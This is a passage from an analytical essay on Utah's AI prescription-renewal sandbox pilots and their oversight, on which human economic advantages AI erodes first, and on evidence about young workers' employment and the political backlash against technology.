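Utah chose to suspend them. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run a regulatory sandbox, a scheme under which a government suspends certain rules so that a company can try a new product under supervision. The agency that normally enforces the rule has to agree. The first agreements were modest. One covered ElizaChat, a wellness app for teenagers. According to TechBuzz News (2024), it gave the company 30 days to correct any conversation that strayed into therapy, for which Utah requires a licence. (Some other states have banned AI therapy instead.)

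The agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, went much further by allowing an AI system to renew prescriptions. The state called it the first programme of its kind in the country. In July 2025 Doctronic had published its own study, in which its AI reached the same diagnosis as human clinicians in four out of five urgent-care video consultations, and a matching treatment plan in 99%. A second article in Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that those results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. The two sides signed the agreement in October 2025 and announced it on 6 January 2026, according to OPEN MINDS's *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*.

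The system can renew about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new prescription, change a dose or handle controlled substances. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state promised not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company kept to its contract. Human doctors were to check the first 250 patients' renewals before they went to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. After that, the company would check only a sample.

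### The medical board objects

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that renewing a prescription isn't clerical work, because someone has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without these checks, they said, patients who keep refilling can spend months or years on the wrong treatment. They also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety.

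The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Boyd and the head of the licensing division replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They denied any financial interest in the outcome. They reminded the board that its role was advisory, and that it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. But they invited the board to review the data and comment on future proposals.

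The board had a point about renewals, but it overstated how firmly the law reserves them for doctors and other prescribers. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) noted that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days' supply, or the amount last dispensed, without a prescriber's approval. The pharmacists rely on their pharmacy's own records, much as Doctronic relies on a national database of filled prescriptions.

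In the memo, the office also accepted some of the criticism. A list of filled prescriptions doesn't show failing kidneys or a recent pregnancy, and the office conceded that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. It decided not to require access to a patient's full health record, because about 22% of Utah adults have no regular doctor and such a rule would shut many of them out. Doctronic would instead have to recommend sharing the record or having a free video appointment. The office also wanted the company to drop flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and to question patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each refill.

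Doctronic's terms of service also needed changes. They stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited most claims to $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the first clause and exempting renewals from the limit.

### The first five months

In May the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and sent 28 to a doctor. The doctors who checked the 72 agreed with about 65 and wanted more information, such as a lab result, on the rest. A second doctor then reviewed those, which left about two that neither doctor would approve. Doctors thought the AI could have recommended renewing about nine of the 28 it sent to them. The AI was therefore too cautious more often than too lax, which the state welcomed.

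Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. A small sample makes it hard to estimate how often rare errors occur. If the second doctors had left 3 out of 100 renewals in dispute, for instance, the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to more than 8%.

The design of the review also favors the AI. The second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate, as it did from 91% to 97%, but could not lower it. The reviewers also judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered, and a doctor reading a transcript may not notice a question that the AI should have asked. Utah's AI office replies in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, that doctors agreed with the AI as often as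 they agreed with each other. This is a reasonable standard for ordinary disagreements, but it wouldn't catch a mistake that the AI and its reviewers share.

The state has set a stricter standard for a second refill pilot, run by Legion Health. Doctors must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. If both pilots measure agreement the same way, Doctronic's early results would fall short.

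There is even less evidence of benefit. In a spring update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no strong evidence that patients were better off, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later. Supporters can point to anecdotes about round-the-clock service in several languages, and to the large number of Americans who do not take their medicines.

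Doctors' organisations weren't reassured. On 25 June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to oppose any move to renewals without a doctor's prior approval until independent evidence showed they were safe. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) had objected in May on similar clinical grounds. Because it represents patients, its objection makes the doctors' case harder to dismiss as self-interest.

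### What has happened since July

The federal government has so far left Utah alone. The Associated Press reported in July (*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026) that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, but it has not given permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026) that a state sandbox can waive state rules but not federal ones, and that a prescribing AI may count as a medical device needing FDA approval.

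Relations with the medical board have improved. By August the board and the AI office had set up a joint working group, and the state had started an independent review of Doctronic's data. Flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, are no longer on the list of drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs must now reach 250 prescriptions separately to qualify for lighter supervision, whereas originally 250 of any kind would have been enough. It is less clear how strict supervision will be after that. The original plan was for doctors to check 1,000 cases after the prescriptions were issued, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second stage.

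The board's protest changed the pilot but did not stop it, and the programme then grew. On 5 October the state announced new pilots and outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). August AI will handle refills, and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for pelvic-floor therapy. Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Boyd's office has also asked the medical board to help it assess about 40 more proposals.

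The biggest step was the approval of Nolla Health, whose app may issue a patient's *first* prescription, not just a renewal. It covers creams and gels for mild acne in adults, and the AI can choose only from pre-approved treatments. Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews the results daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The pilot runs until October 2027. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations, according to ASCO AI in Oncology.

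Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, and it needed a new decision from the AI office to continue. The office can grant two one-year extensions. An exemption like this is much weaker than a change in the law, because it covers one company and one product for a limited time and the state can cancel it for any reason. But the sandbox is meant to find out which rules the legislature should change, so a successful pilot could lead to a permanent exemption for everyone. Texas and Wyoming have similar schemes, and Doctronic has also talked to regulators in Arizona.

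### What a licence certifies when AI did the work

In Utah, each of these prescriptions still goes out under the name and licence of a human doctor, who has approved either the prescription itself or the procedure the AI follows. The companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or insure themselves, and may not broadly disclaim liability.

This changes what a doctor's name on a prescription means. Patients normally assume that the doctor knows medicine and has thought about their particular case. They can still assume the doctor knows medicine, because doctors sit their examinations under supervision and can't hand them to a chatbot. But once doctors check only a sample of prescriptions, patients can't assume that the doctor has thought about their case. The name then mostly guarantees that there is someone to sue or discipline if things go wrong.

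That guarantee is worth having, but an insurance company could pay for mistakes just as well as a doctor. The better argument for requiring a doctor is that only someone with training can recognise a bad renewal in the sample or tell when the whole system has started to go wrong. This works only if reviewers think about what they read. The American College of Physicians warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily, and a reviewer who has agreed with the last 300 renewals will be tempted to agree with the next. It also works only as long as doctors judge these cases better than the AI does, since worse reviewers would make the system less safe by overruling it.

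A doctor's licence also protects the profession's income less once software can work under it. Refills that once needed many doctors could go out under the names of a few, and pay could fall as it did in the worked example when 100 holders could make 400 units. The doctors who supervise the systems may do well, while the profession as a whole loses work that the law still reserves for it.

Another option is to license the AI itself. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI tools which increasingly act like clinicians need a common standard of readiness for practice, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Utah is considering a similar approach, and its slides for the board include a scheme modelled on a doctor's career, with training that the FDA evaluates, a "digital residency" under state monitoring, and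 continuing enforcement by the licensing division. But software changes faster than doctors do, and Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy who sits on Utah's advisory group, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

A licence for software could protect patients without protecting doctors' pay, because one approved system can serve any number of people. Whether patients would pay less depends on how many companies get approval. In the worked example, a single approved company could hire general workers at $20 an hour for the remaining half-hour of each unit. Its most profitable price would be $36.25, just below the $37.50 that the 100 licence holders charged. It would make a profit of about $5,500 an hour, almost exactly what the licence had been worth to them. Only competition between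 approved companies would bring the price down towards $10.

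## The order in which advantages erode

A licence can hold up a practitioner's pay long after software can do the work, so AI's abilities alone don't settle which advantages go first. An advantage tends to erode early when most of these conditions hold:

- The output is digital, so software can deliver it as well as produce it.
- The buyer can check its quality cheaply.
- A mistake costs little.
- No law reserves the work for particular people.
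- The buyer doesn't care whether a person did it, or can't tell.

*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) lists almost the same conditions for the office work whose pay AI undercuts most. The conditions concern how fast an advantage erodes once AI can do the work tolerably well, not when AI gets that good. Usable machine translation came years before polished AI job applications, but translators lost ground over more than a decade, while tailored applications lost much of their value to employers within months.

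### The buyer's choice

Most of the conditions fit into one sum. Suppose a person charges *F* for a job and AI costs *c*. There is a chance *q* that the AI makes a serious mistake the person would have avoided, and the mistake costs the buyer *L*. Checking the AI's work costs *K* and catches the mistake. The buyer would also pay an extra *H* to have a person do it. If the law allows it, the buyer switches to AI when

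*F* > *c* + min(*K*, *qL*) + *H*

The middle term is the smaller of *K* and *qL*, because a sensible buyer checks only when checking costs less than the mistakes it prevents.

Suppose a translator charges $60, a free AI makes a serious mistake one time in ten, and the buyer has no preference for a human (all figures are made up). In a catalogue entry, a mistake costs $50, so the expected loss is $5 and the buyer uses the AI's text unchecked. In a leaflet for patients, a mistake costs $20,000, so the expected loss is $2,000 and the buyer pays a checker $40 to review the AI's draft. In a court hearing, nobody can check live speech in time. Even if the AI makes a serious mistake in only one hearing in fifty, a mistake costs $100,000, so the expected loss is $2,000 and the buyer is better off hiring an interpreter for $566.

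An advantage can erode early if the work is easy to check or if mistakes do little harm. Translation was an early case because mistakes in a catalogue entry, for example, matter little, even though a buyer who reads only one language can't judge the translation.

A preference for human work protects workers only if buyers can tell whether a human did the work. Employers might well prefer letters that applicants wrote themselves, but the Dutch recruiters did no better than chance at spotting the ones written with AI.

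### The ranking

The table lists advantages in the order they should erode. "Measured" means researchers have seen the advantage shrink and have a good case that AI is responsible. "Partly measured" means they have seen part of the change, or disagree about its cause. "Conjecture" means the ranking rests on the conditions alone.

| Advantage | Digital output | Cheap to check | Mistakes cheap | No legal bar | Buyer accepts a machine | Evidence |
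|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written fluency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can't tell | Measured |
| Translation | Yes | No | Often | Mostly | Mostly | Measured |
| Freelance credentials | Yes | Often | Often | Mostly | Mostly | Partly measured |
| Junior professional work | Yes | Yes, by seniors | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly measured |
| Unlicensed expert advice | Yes | No | Varies | Yes | Varies | Conjecture |
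| Licensed advice | Yes | No | No | For self-help only | Varies | Partly measured |
| Licensed acts, such as prescribing | Yes | No | No | No | Varies | Conjecture |
| Personal presence | No | Varies | Varies | Mostly | Often not | Conjecture |
| Networks and ownership | Not a service | – | – | – | – | Conjecture |

For freelance credentials, the conditions apply to the work that the credentials show a freelancer can do. The evidence is only partial, because reviews gained value on Freelancer.com in 2023 but seem to have lost some value on Upwork since then.

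AI erodes the advantages of junior professionals before those of independent advisers. Senior colleagues already check trainees' memos before they reach the client, and they can check AI drafts the same way. A client who replaces a solo consultant with AI has no such colleague to check the drafts.

Licensed advice counts as partly measured because researchers have found AI writing in a growing share of court filings by people without lawyers, but nobody has yet shown how this affects lawyers' incomes. Utah's pilots test whether AI can renew prescriptions safely and don't measure doctors' pay.

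The ranking would be in doubt if lawyers' fees for routine advice fell before those of unlicensed consultants, or if junior jobs held up wherever AI could do the work and seniors could check it. So far, large studies have covered only the junior jobs.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied its records for 3.5–5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, and sorted their occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Where there were 100 young people in exposed jobs, there are now 89, and there would be 110 if those jobs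 had kept pace. That is a shortfall of 19%. On data to July 2025 it was 15%. (The 13% and 16% in earlier versions of the study come from a different calculation, which allowed for each firm's overall hiring.)

Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by 4%, compared with 6% across the sample. The firms shrank their young workforce by hiring less. Young people left exposed jobs less often than before, and their departure rate fell at least as much as it did in unexposed jobs.

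How people use AI seems to matter for young workers' employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of requests to its chatbot Claude, which separate handing over a task from asking for help with it. Where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. Requests for help were not associated with this decline, and were associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs also fell most steeply in the states where people use Claude most. These findings fit the ranking, but they are correlations.

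The largest doubt is how to account for education. Young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. If AI is good at the textbook knowledge that degrees teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and 18 points is nearer the truth. The 9-point estimate is nearer if graduates would be struggling anyway because they learned less during the pandemic.

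The gap is also much larger in ADP's payroll records than in the American Community Survey. From 2022 to 2024 it was about 13 points in the payroll data and 2 in the survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs than in others. This may be partly because licences and public budgets protect many of those jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey also account for some of the difference.

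A second government source shows a clearer decline. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used matched employer-employee records and found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the most exposed combinations of industry and state over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Hiring began to fall immediately, which complicates the AI explanation. Few firms could have rebuilt their junior jobs around a chatbot in the first few weeks, so either managers hired less in anticipation of AI or something else reduced hiring at the same time.

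### Why Danish records show so little

Unlike the American payroll data, the Danish data in Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, show which workplaces had adopted AI. The researchers surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in eleven exposed occupations from accounting to teaching, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users earned about 4–9% more than similar non-users, but that gap existed before ChatGPT came out and hadn't changed two years after its release. The estimates rule out an average effect of chatbots on earnings larger than 2%. Even daily users and those who reported saving more than an hour a day had seen no extra growth in pay.

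This conflicts with the American results less than it seems to. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little change in base pay and no comparable loss among experienced workers, who make up most of the Danish sample. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed Danish occupations. The dispute is over what caused that decline, because workplaces that encouraged chatbots cut back on young workers no more than other workplaces did.

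Suppose every accounting firm in a town takes on a fifth fewer trainees, whether or not it encourages chatbots. Comparing accounting with plumbing shows a 20% fall, while comparing the accounting firms with one another shows no difference. The fall may have nothing to do with AI, or AI may affect even firms that haven't adopted it, because their clients now do simple work themselves or their managers expect to need fewer trainees soon. Humlum and Vestergaard accept that such expectations would push their estimates towards zero, though they argue from several other checks that these spillovers are small. Comparing firms is also imperfect because about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to promote them.

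The Danish study is good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 didn't cause the decline through the firms that adopted them, but it is weaker evidence about 2026 because its records stop in December 2024. Since then, AI agents have become able to take over much longer stretches of work, and the American gap has grown.

One Danish result bears directly on the legal condition. Chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, particularly IT support and office work, which need no formal credential, but not into accountancy or teaching, which require years of prior education. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but few people switched, and some may have taken up chatbots because they were new to the job.

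### Interest rates, remote work and a slow job market

Higher interest rates explain little of this fall in hiring, although the US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their 18-point gap did not change when they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, partly because the most sensitive jobs are in fields like construction, where AI exposure is low. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. But their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some effects on office jobs. Tucker estimates that interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment.

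The pandemic is a stronger alternative explanation. Exposed occupations boomed in 2020, when office staff could work from home, and young people's employment in them rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points reversed the boom, which was over by late 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. Remote work may still matter, because it makes juniors harder to train. Other researchers, using online profiles and job postings, found that it explains much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow their method with payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a decline.

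American employers have been hiring and dismissing fewer people of all kinds, which hurts newcomers most because they don't yet have a job to keep. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* treats this as a major cause of graduates' troubles and finds no large job losses from AI in high-tech industries. But those industries employ only about a tenth of college-educated workers, and jobs exposed to AI exist in other industries too. According to Higher Ed Dive, the economists Rodgers and Kassens attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills. In their account, employers now require more of beginners rather than replacing them with AI.

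AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in office jobs exposed to it, but nobody has established by how much. The evidence that hiring has declined is much stronger than the evidence on how much of the decline AI caused.

### Do experienced people gain first?

The ranking treats AI as something that erodes advantages. A rival view holds that it first enlarges the advantage of people who already know their field. Hidalgo-Pérez (2026), in *The AI-Driven Skill Premium*, turns this view into a model in which AI helps only workers who can catch its mistakes. With expertise *h* on a scale from 0 to 1, the gain from a mature AI works out at about

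0.8 − 0.5 / (*h* + 0.08)

The 0.8 is what AI could add, and the rest is the cost of supervising it. A senior with *h* = 0.70 gains 0.16. The gain falls to zero at about *h* = 0.54, and AI makes a beginner at 0.15 much less productive. Hidalgo-Pérez sets the threshold using the experiment in which consultants with GPT-4 did worse on a problem beyond the model's abilities.

Expertise also loses value over time in the model, faster when AI improves faster, so workers have to study to keep up. Those with savings and secure jobs can spend up to half their time learning, compared with 8% for those without. An insecure senior who starts at 0.65 therefore falls below the threshold and ends up among the losers, so having time and money helps workers in the model more than being older does. (Hidalgo-Pérez calls these resources "positional capital", which is unrelated to Hirsch's positional goods.)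 Over ten years of the simulation, the vulnerable group's real pay falls by 28.7% and the experts' rises by 13.5%, which raises the ratio of expert to vulnerable pay from 1.33 to 2.12.

The argument depends on the assumption that better AI is harder to supervise, by just enough to keep the threshold where it is. If better AI instead makes fewer mistakes, supervision matters less, and so does the threshold. The beginner's large loss is also hard to reconcile with the results for customer-support agents, among whom novices gained most.

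American wage data support a milder version. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) compares the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the quarter least exposed, from 2018 to June 2026. In the most exposed group, each extra year of schooling used to go with about 7.5% higher pay, and that premium has dropped by roughly half a percentage point relative to the least exposed group. This shrinks the pay advantage of a four-year degree from about 35% to 32%.

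An extra year of experience became more valuable early in a career and less valuable late. It added 0.26 points more than before for someone three years in and 0.12 points less for someone with 25 years, with the change turning negative at about 18 years. Added up, these yearly changes mean that a worker with 18 years' experience has gained nearly 3% on a newcomer and one with 30 years about 1.5%, so mid-career workers have done best. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that AI supplies what people learn from books and makes practical judgement more useful, while some of the oldest workers' know-how belongs to methods that AI is replacing.

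These shifts are real but small after three and a half years, and far smaller than the gap in the simulation. They fit the ranking reasonably well if experienced judgement counts as an advantage that AI erodes later than schooling, but they don't show how long that advantage will last.

### What may become scarcer

As Brookings pointed out, experts will become scarcer if firms stop training juniors. In *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, Lovett (2026) compares a profession's experts to a shared pasture to explain why firms might stop anyway. A firm that cuts its trainee posts keeps all the savings, but the eventual shortage affects every firm that hires from the profession. A firm that keeps training pays the full cost and may lose its trainees to rivals. Nursing and the building trades are less vulnerable because novices there learn by doing physical work that AI doesn't take over. Lovett's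 prediction assumes that AI will continue to need expert supervision.

Work that is verifiably human may also gain value. McGurk and Khachaturov distinguish three sources of this value: another person's attention, as in therapy or tutoring; an object's origin, as with handmade pottery; and a professional's acceptance of blame when something goes wrong. The evidence is strongest for objects. Studies they cite show that people value products more when they are labeled "handmade", and identical pictures more when they believe a human made them. In one set of auctions, even slight AI involvement cut what people would pay for artworks by a surprisingly large amount.

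A market for human-made work could have high prices and still support few workers. McGurk and Khachaturov acknowledge that factory goods didn't make most handicraft workers rich. Cheaper goods pushed down these workers' earnings and eventually displaced much of the trade. The premium for human work also might not reach the care workers who already provide human attention, many of whom are women and migrants on low pay.

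The premium also depends on proof. Anyone can write "made by a human" on a website, so the claim is the sort of signal that AI makes worthless. McGurk and Khachaturov want verification systems that can be audited and that protect workers' privacy and bargaining power. Their test would be whether human judgement or attention is part of what the customer is buying, so an illustrator who used AI to tidy a background wouldn't automatically lose the label. The auction results suggest that some buyers would be stricter.

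Networks should hold their value for a related reason. AI can write polished introductions to a thousand investors in a morning, so a call from someone an investor already trusts stands out more than it used to. No study has measured this, though employers' turn to past reviews on Freelancer.com is consistent with it.

Ownership is likely to last longest, because landlords and shareholders can earn income without doing anything a machine can't. *AI and Jobs* sets out the standard economic view that better machines shift income towards their owners when they easily replace workers, as self-checkouts replace cashiers, but make workers more valuable when the two need each other, as pilots and autopilots do.

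But not every business owner will keep the gains from AI. Suppose a consultancy earns $10 million and pays $7 million of it in wages, and AI cuts the wage bill to $3 million. If rivals can buy the same AI, they will undercut the consultancy until most of the $4 million saving has gone to clients. The owners keep the saving only if something else shuts rivals out, such as a brand, exclusive data or control of the AI itself. McGurk and Khachaturov therefore expect the large gains to go to those who control AI infrastructure, not to firms that merely build on it. Land is safer still, because better software doesn't add to the supply of unspoilt seashore, to use Hirsch's example, and people with gains to spend will bid more for it.

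### Faster AI and capable robots

With faster progress, these advantages would erode closer together in time. Better AI lowers *q*, the term in the buyer's calculation for the chance of a serious mistake. As *q* approaches zero, it no longer matters whether mistakes are expensive or hard to check, which are the main differences between a catalogue translation and a consultant's advice. Advantages in digital work would then erode almost at once wherever the law allows AI to do the work and buyers don't insist on a person. Licensed professionals would keep their legal protection, but more of their clients would use AI instead of hiring them.

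Rapid AI progress could also cut short the advantage of experienced staff. In Hidalgo-Pérez's model, secure and insecure workers can both keep up if AI improves slowly enough, and neither can if it improves very fast. At speeds in between, only secure workers can relearn their jobs in time. The shortage of experts that Lovett predicts would also matter much less if experts no longer had to check AI's work.

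Capable robots would remove the protection that physical work now has. Hidalgo-Pérez treats manual and care work as almost unexposed to AI, and Lovett makes the same assumption in calling some trades safer. The change would probably come more slowly than in offices, because a firm can copy software for next to nothing but has to build, pay for and maintain each robot. Otherwise, the same conditions should apply. Warehouse picking would be automated early, since a wrong item is easy to spot and replace and nobody needs a licence to pick it. Electricians would keep their protection longer, because bad wiring can stay hidden until it starts a fire and many places license the trade. Nurses have similar protection, and many patients would also rather have a person at the bedside.

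## How lost advantage turns into political resistance

People fight to keep an advantage only if they feel or expect its loss, blame the technology, organise with others in the same position, and reach someone with the power to help, such as a legislator, regulator or judge. Most cases seem to stall at the blaming or organising stage. The groups that complete all four steps tend to be small, and to have an association and a law to defend before the technology threatens them.

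### Feeling a loss or expecting one

Many of the losses AI causes have no obvious victim. A graduate rejected by an accounting firm, for example, rarely learns whether AI was the reason, whereas a subtitler knows when an agency cuts the rate per minute of video.

People can also react to a loss that hasn't happened yet. In *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (2025), the political scientist Carlo Knotz used an OECD survey of 27 countries. About a third of working-age respondents thought that a robot, software or AI was likely to replace them within five years, and graduates were about as worried as everyone else. The survey took place in October and November 2022, so graduates were already worried before ChatGPT came out.

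### Losing standing without losing income

People can earn more than before and still fall behind others, as the American taxi drivers did. *Who is left behind* separates falling behind from getting poorer by measuring how people's incomes rank against others'. It attributes support for the populist radical right (parties that combine nationalism with hostility to established elites) more to lost rank than to worsening finances.

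Other researchers measure loss against people's own past or their expectations. Equitable Growth's *Populist voters feel a sense of loss that is reshaping democracies* draws on European surveys in which respondents rated their finances, political power and social status today and 25 years ago. Those who felt their position had declined were significantly more likely to support populist parties. Voters on the right mostly felt they had lost political voice, while those on the left felt less respected. *Disappointed Expectations* (Kurer and van Staalduinen, 2022) compares the status Germans expected as children with the status they reached as adults.

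In *The Declining Middle*, Thomas Kurer followed workers in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom over time who did the kind of routine jobs that computers were taking over. They supported conservative and right-wing populist parties because they feared social decline, not because they were in hardship. That support faded as soon as they left routine work, whether they moved to something better or worse. If AI has the same effect, the angriest people will be those who still have their jobs but can see the work shrinking, such as an experienced translator with half the usual orders.

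*Automation and political realignment* casts some doubt on this account. It followed British workers from 1991 to 2008 and found no significant turn towards authoritarian values among those in routine jobs. Losing a job made people more supportive of redistribution, and moving up to a better one made them more liberal on both social and economic questions. In separate survey data, anxiety about status explained little of the link between automation risk and authoritarian values. These findings and Kurer's can both be right, because Kurer studied party support, and a worker may switch to a party that promises protection without changing deeper beliefs.

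### Robots and votes

The best evidence that losses from technology affect politics concerns industrial robots. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which jobs each person would probably have held in the labour market before robots arrived, because a welder who lost his job to a robot and became a security guard would seem unaffected if judged by his current job. They combined this estimate with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the person's country was adopting robots. People with higher exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even after allowing for their views on immigration, tradition, status and globalisation.

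*We Were The Robots* (2019), an earlier version of the research, found that people exposed to automation also felt worse off, were less satisfied with democracy and doubted that they could influence politics. People who think they have no influence may still vote for a protest party, but they are hard to recruit for a campaign.

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) asked in *Political machinery* whether robots decided the 2016 US presidential election. They measured each area's exposure by combining how fast each industry added robots between 2011 and 2015 with how many local people worked in it, so an area with many car plants counted as heavily exposed. They compared Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote with the Republican share in 2012. A local slump could change both the vote and which industries remained, so they used each area's industries in 1980 as an instrumental variable.

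Each additional robot per thousand workers raised Trump's vote share by about 1.3 percentage points. A county at the 75th percentile of robot exposure therefore swung about 0.9 points further towards Trump than one at the 25th. If robot use had grown 95% less, the estimate implies that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency, by 278 electoral votes to 260.

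The study is good evidence that robots helped Trump, but weak evidence that they won him the election. Clinton's hypothetical margin in Pennsylvania is only 0.01% of the vote, and Trump still wins if robot growth is 75% lower. Comparing counties within the same state, without the instrumental variable, puts the effect at about 0.5 points per robot. At that size, only Michigan would have changed hands, and Trump would have won with 290 electoral votes.

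Robots also affect people who keep their jobs, by removing the better jobs they might have moved into. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Career Values for Labor Markets*, used about 19 million American résumés from 2000 to 2017 to work out which jobs people in each occupation usually move into. They combined this with wages to estimate each occupation's "career value", the lifetime earnings someone in it can expect. A job with modest pay but good promotion prospects can have a higher career value than a better-paid job with poor prospects.

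According to the same researchers' summary for Brookings, *Robotization and occupational mobility* (2026), rising wages added about $16,100 to the average career value between 2000 and 2016, but declining chances of moving up reduced it by $12,500. One more robot per thousand workers lowered local career values by about 1.5%, or $3,360. Lower wages accounted for two-thirds of that loss and worse prospects for the rest. Workers with 6 to 20 years' experience lost the most.

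In areas where career values were one standard deviation lower, Trump's 2016 vote share was about 0.67 points higher, after allowing for the 2012 result. To rule out purely local causes, Petrova and colleagues predicted each area's career values from the same occupations more than 100 miles away. This estimate therefore reflects poor career prospects from any cause, not just robots, and the researchers are cautious about calling the effect on votes causal.

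Effects of around one percentage point matter in close elections but hardly at all in others. They are also evidence only that voters in affected places moved towards a particular party, not that those voters were demanding limits on robots.

### Blaming something else

Trump barely mentioned technology in his 2016 campaign. Frey and colleagues point out that his promise to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs implied restrictions on automation, since machines had taken many of them, but they doubt that many voters noticed. Still, in a 2014 survey of Americans who were out of work, 35% gave technology as a reason, slightly more than the 32% who cited jobs going overseas. In 2017, 58% of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines, but neither opinion became a political campaign.

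*The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that workers still blame their insecurity mainly on trade and immigration. Andrew Yang centered his 2020 presidential campaign on jobs lost to machines and never attracted broad support. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which candidates gained less support by promising to protect workers from technology than by promising to protect them from offshoring.

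One likely reason is that trade has an obvious remedy, a tariff, and somebody abroad to blame. Machines are more awkward to blame, because the voter's own employer bought them and the voter may enjoy the cheaper goods. AI might be easier to blame than robots, since its makers are famous companies with famous owners. In *AI & Jobs*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects Democrats to adopt a jobs message that attacks both AI and big technology firms. Petrova and colleagues report that American politicians already changed their positions and campaigns as robots altered local job markets.

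### Why a hundred people can beat a hundred thousand

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups whose members each have a lot at stake often defeat large groups that have more at stake in total. In the earlier licensing example, the licence gave each of its 100 holders $55 an hour more than an open market would have, and it cost customers $8,525 an hour in total. Suppose there are 100,000 customers and the market operates for 2,000 hours a year. Abolishing the licence would then cost each holder $110,000 a year and save each customer about $170.

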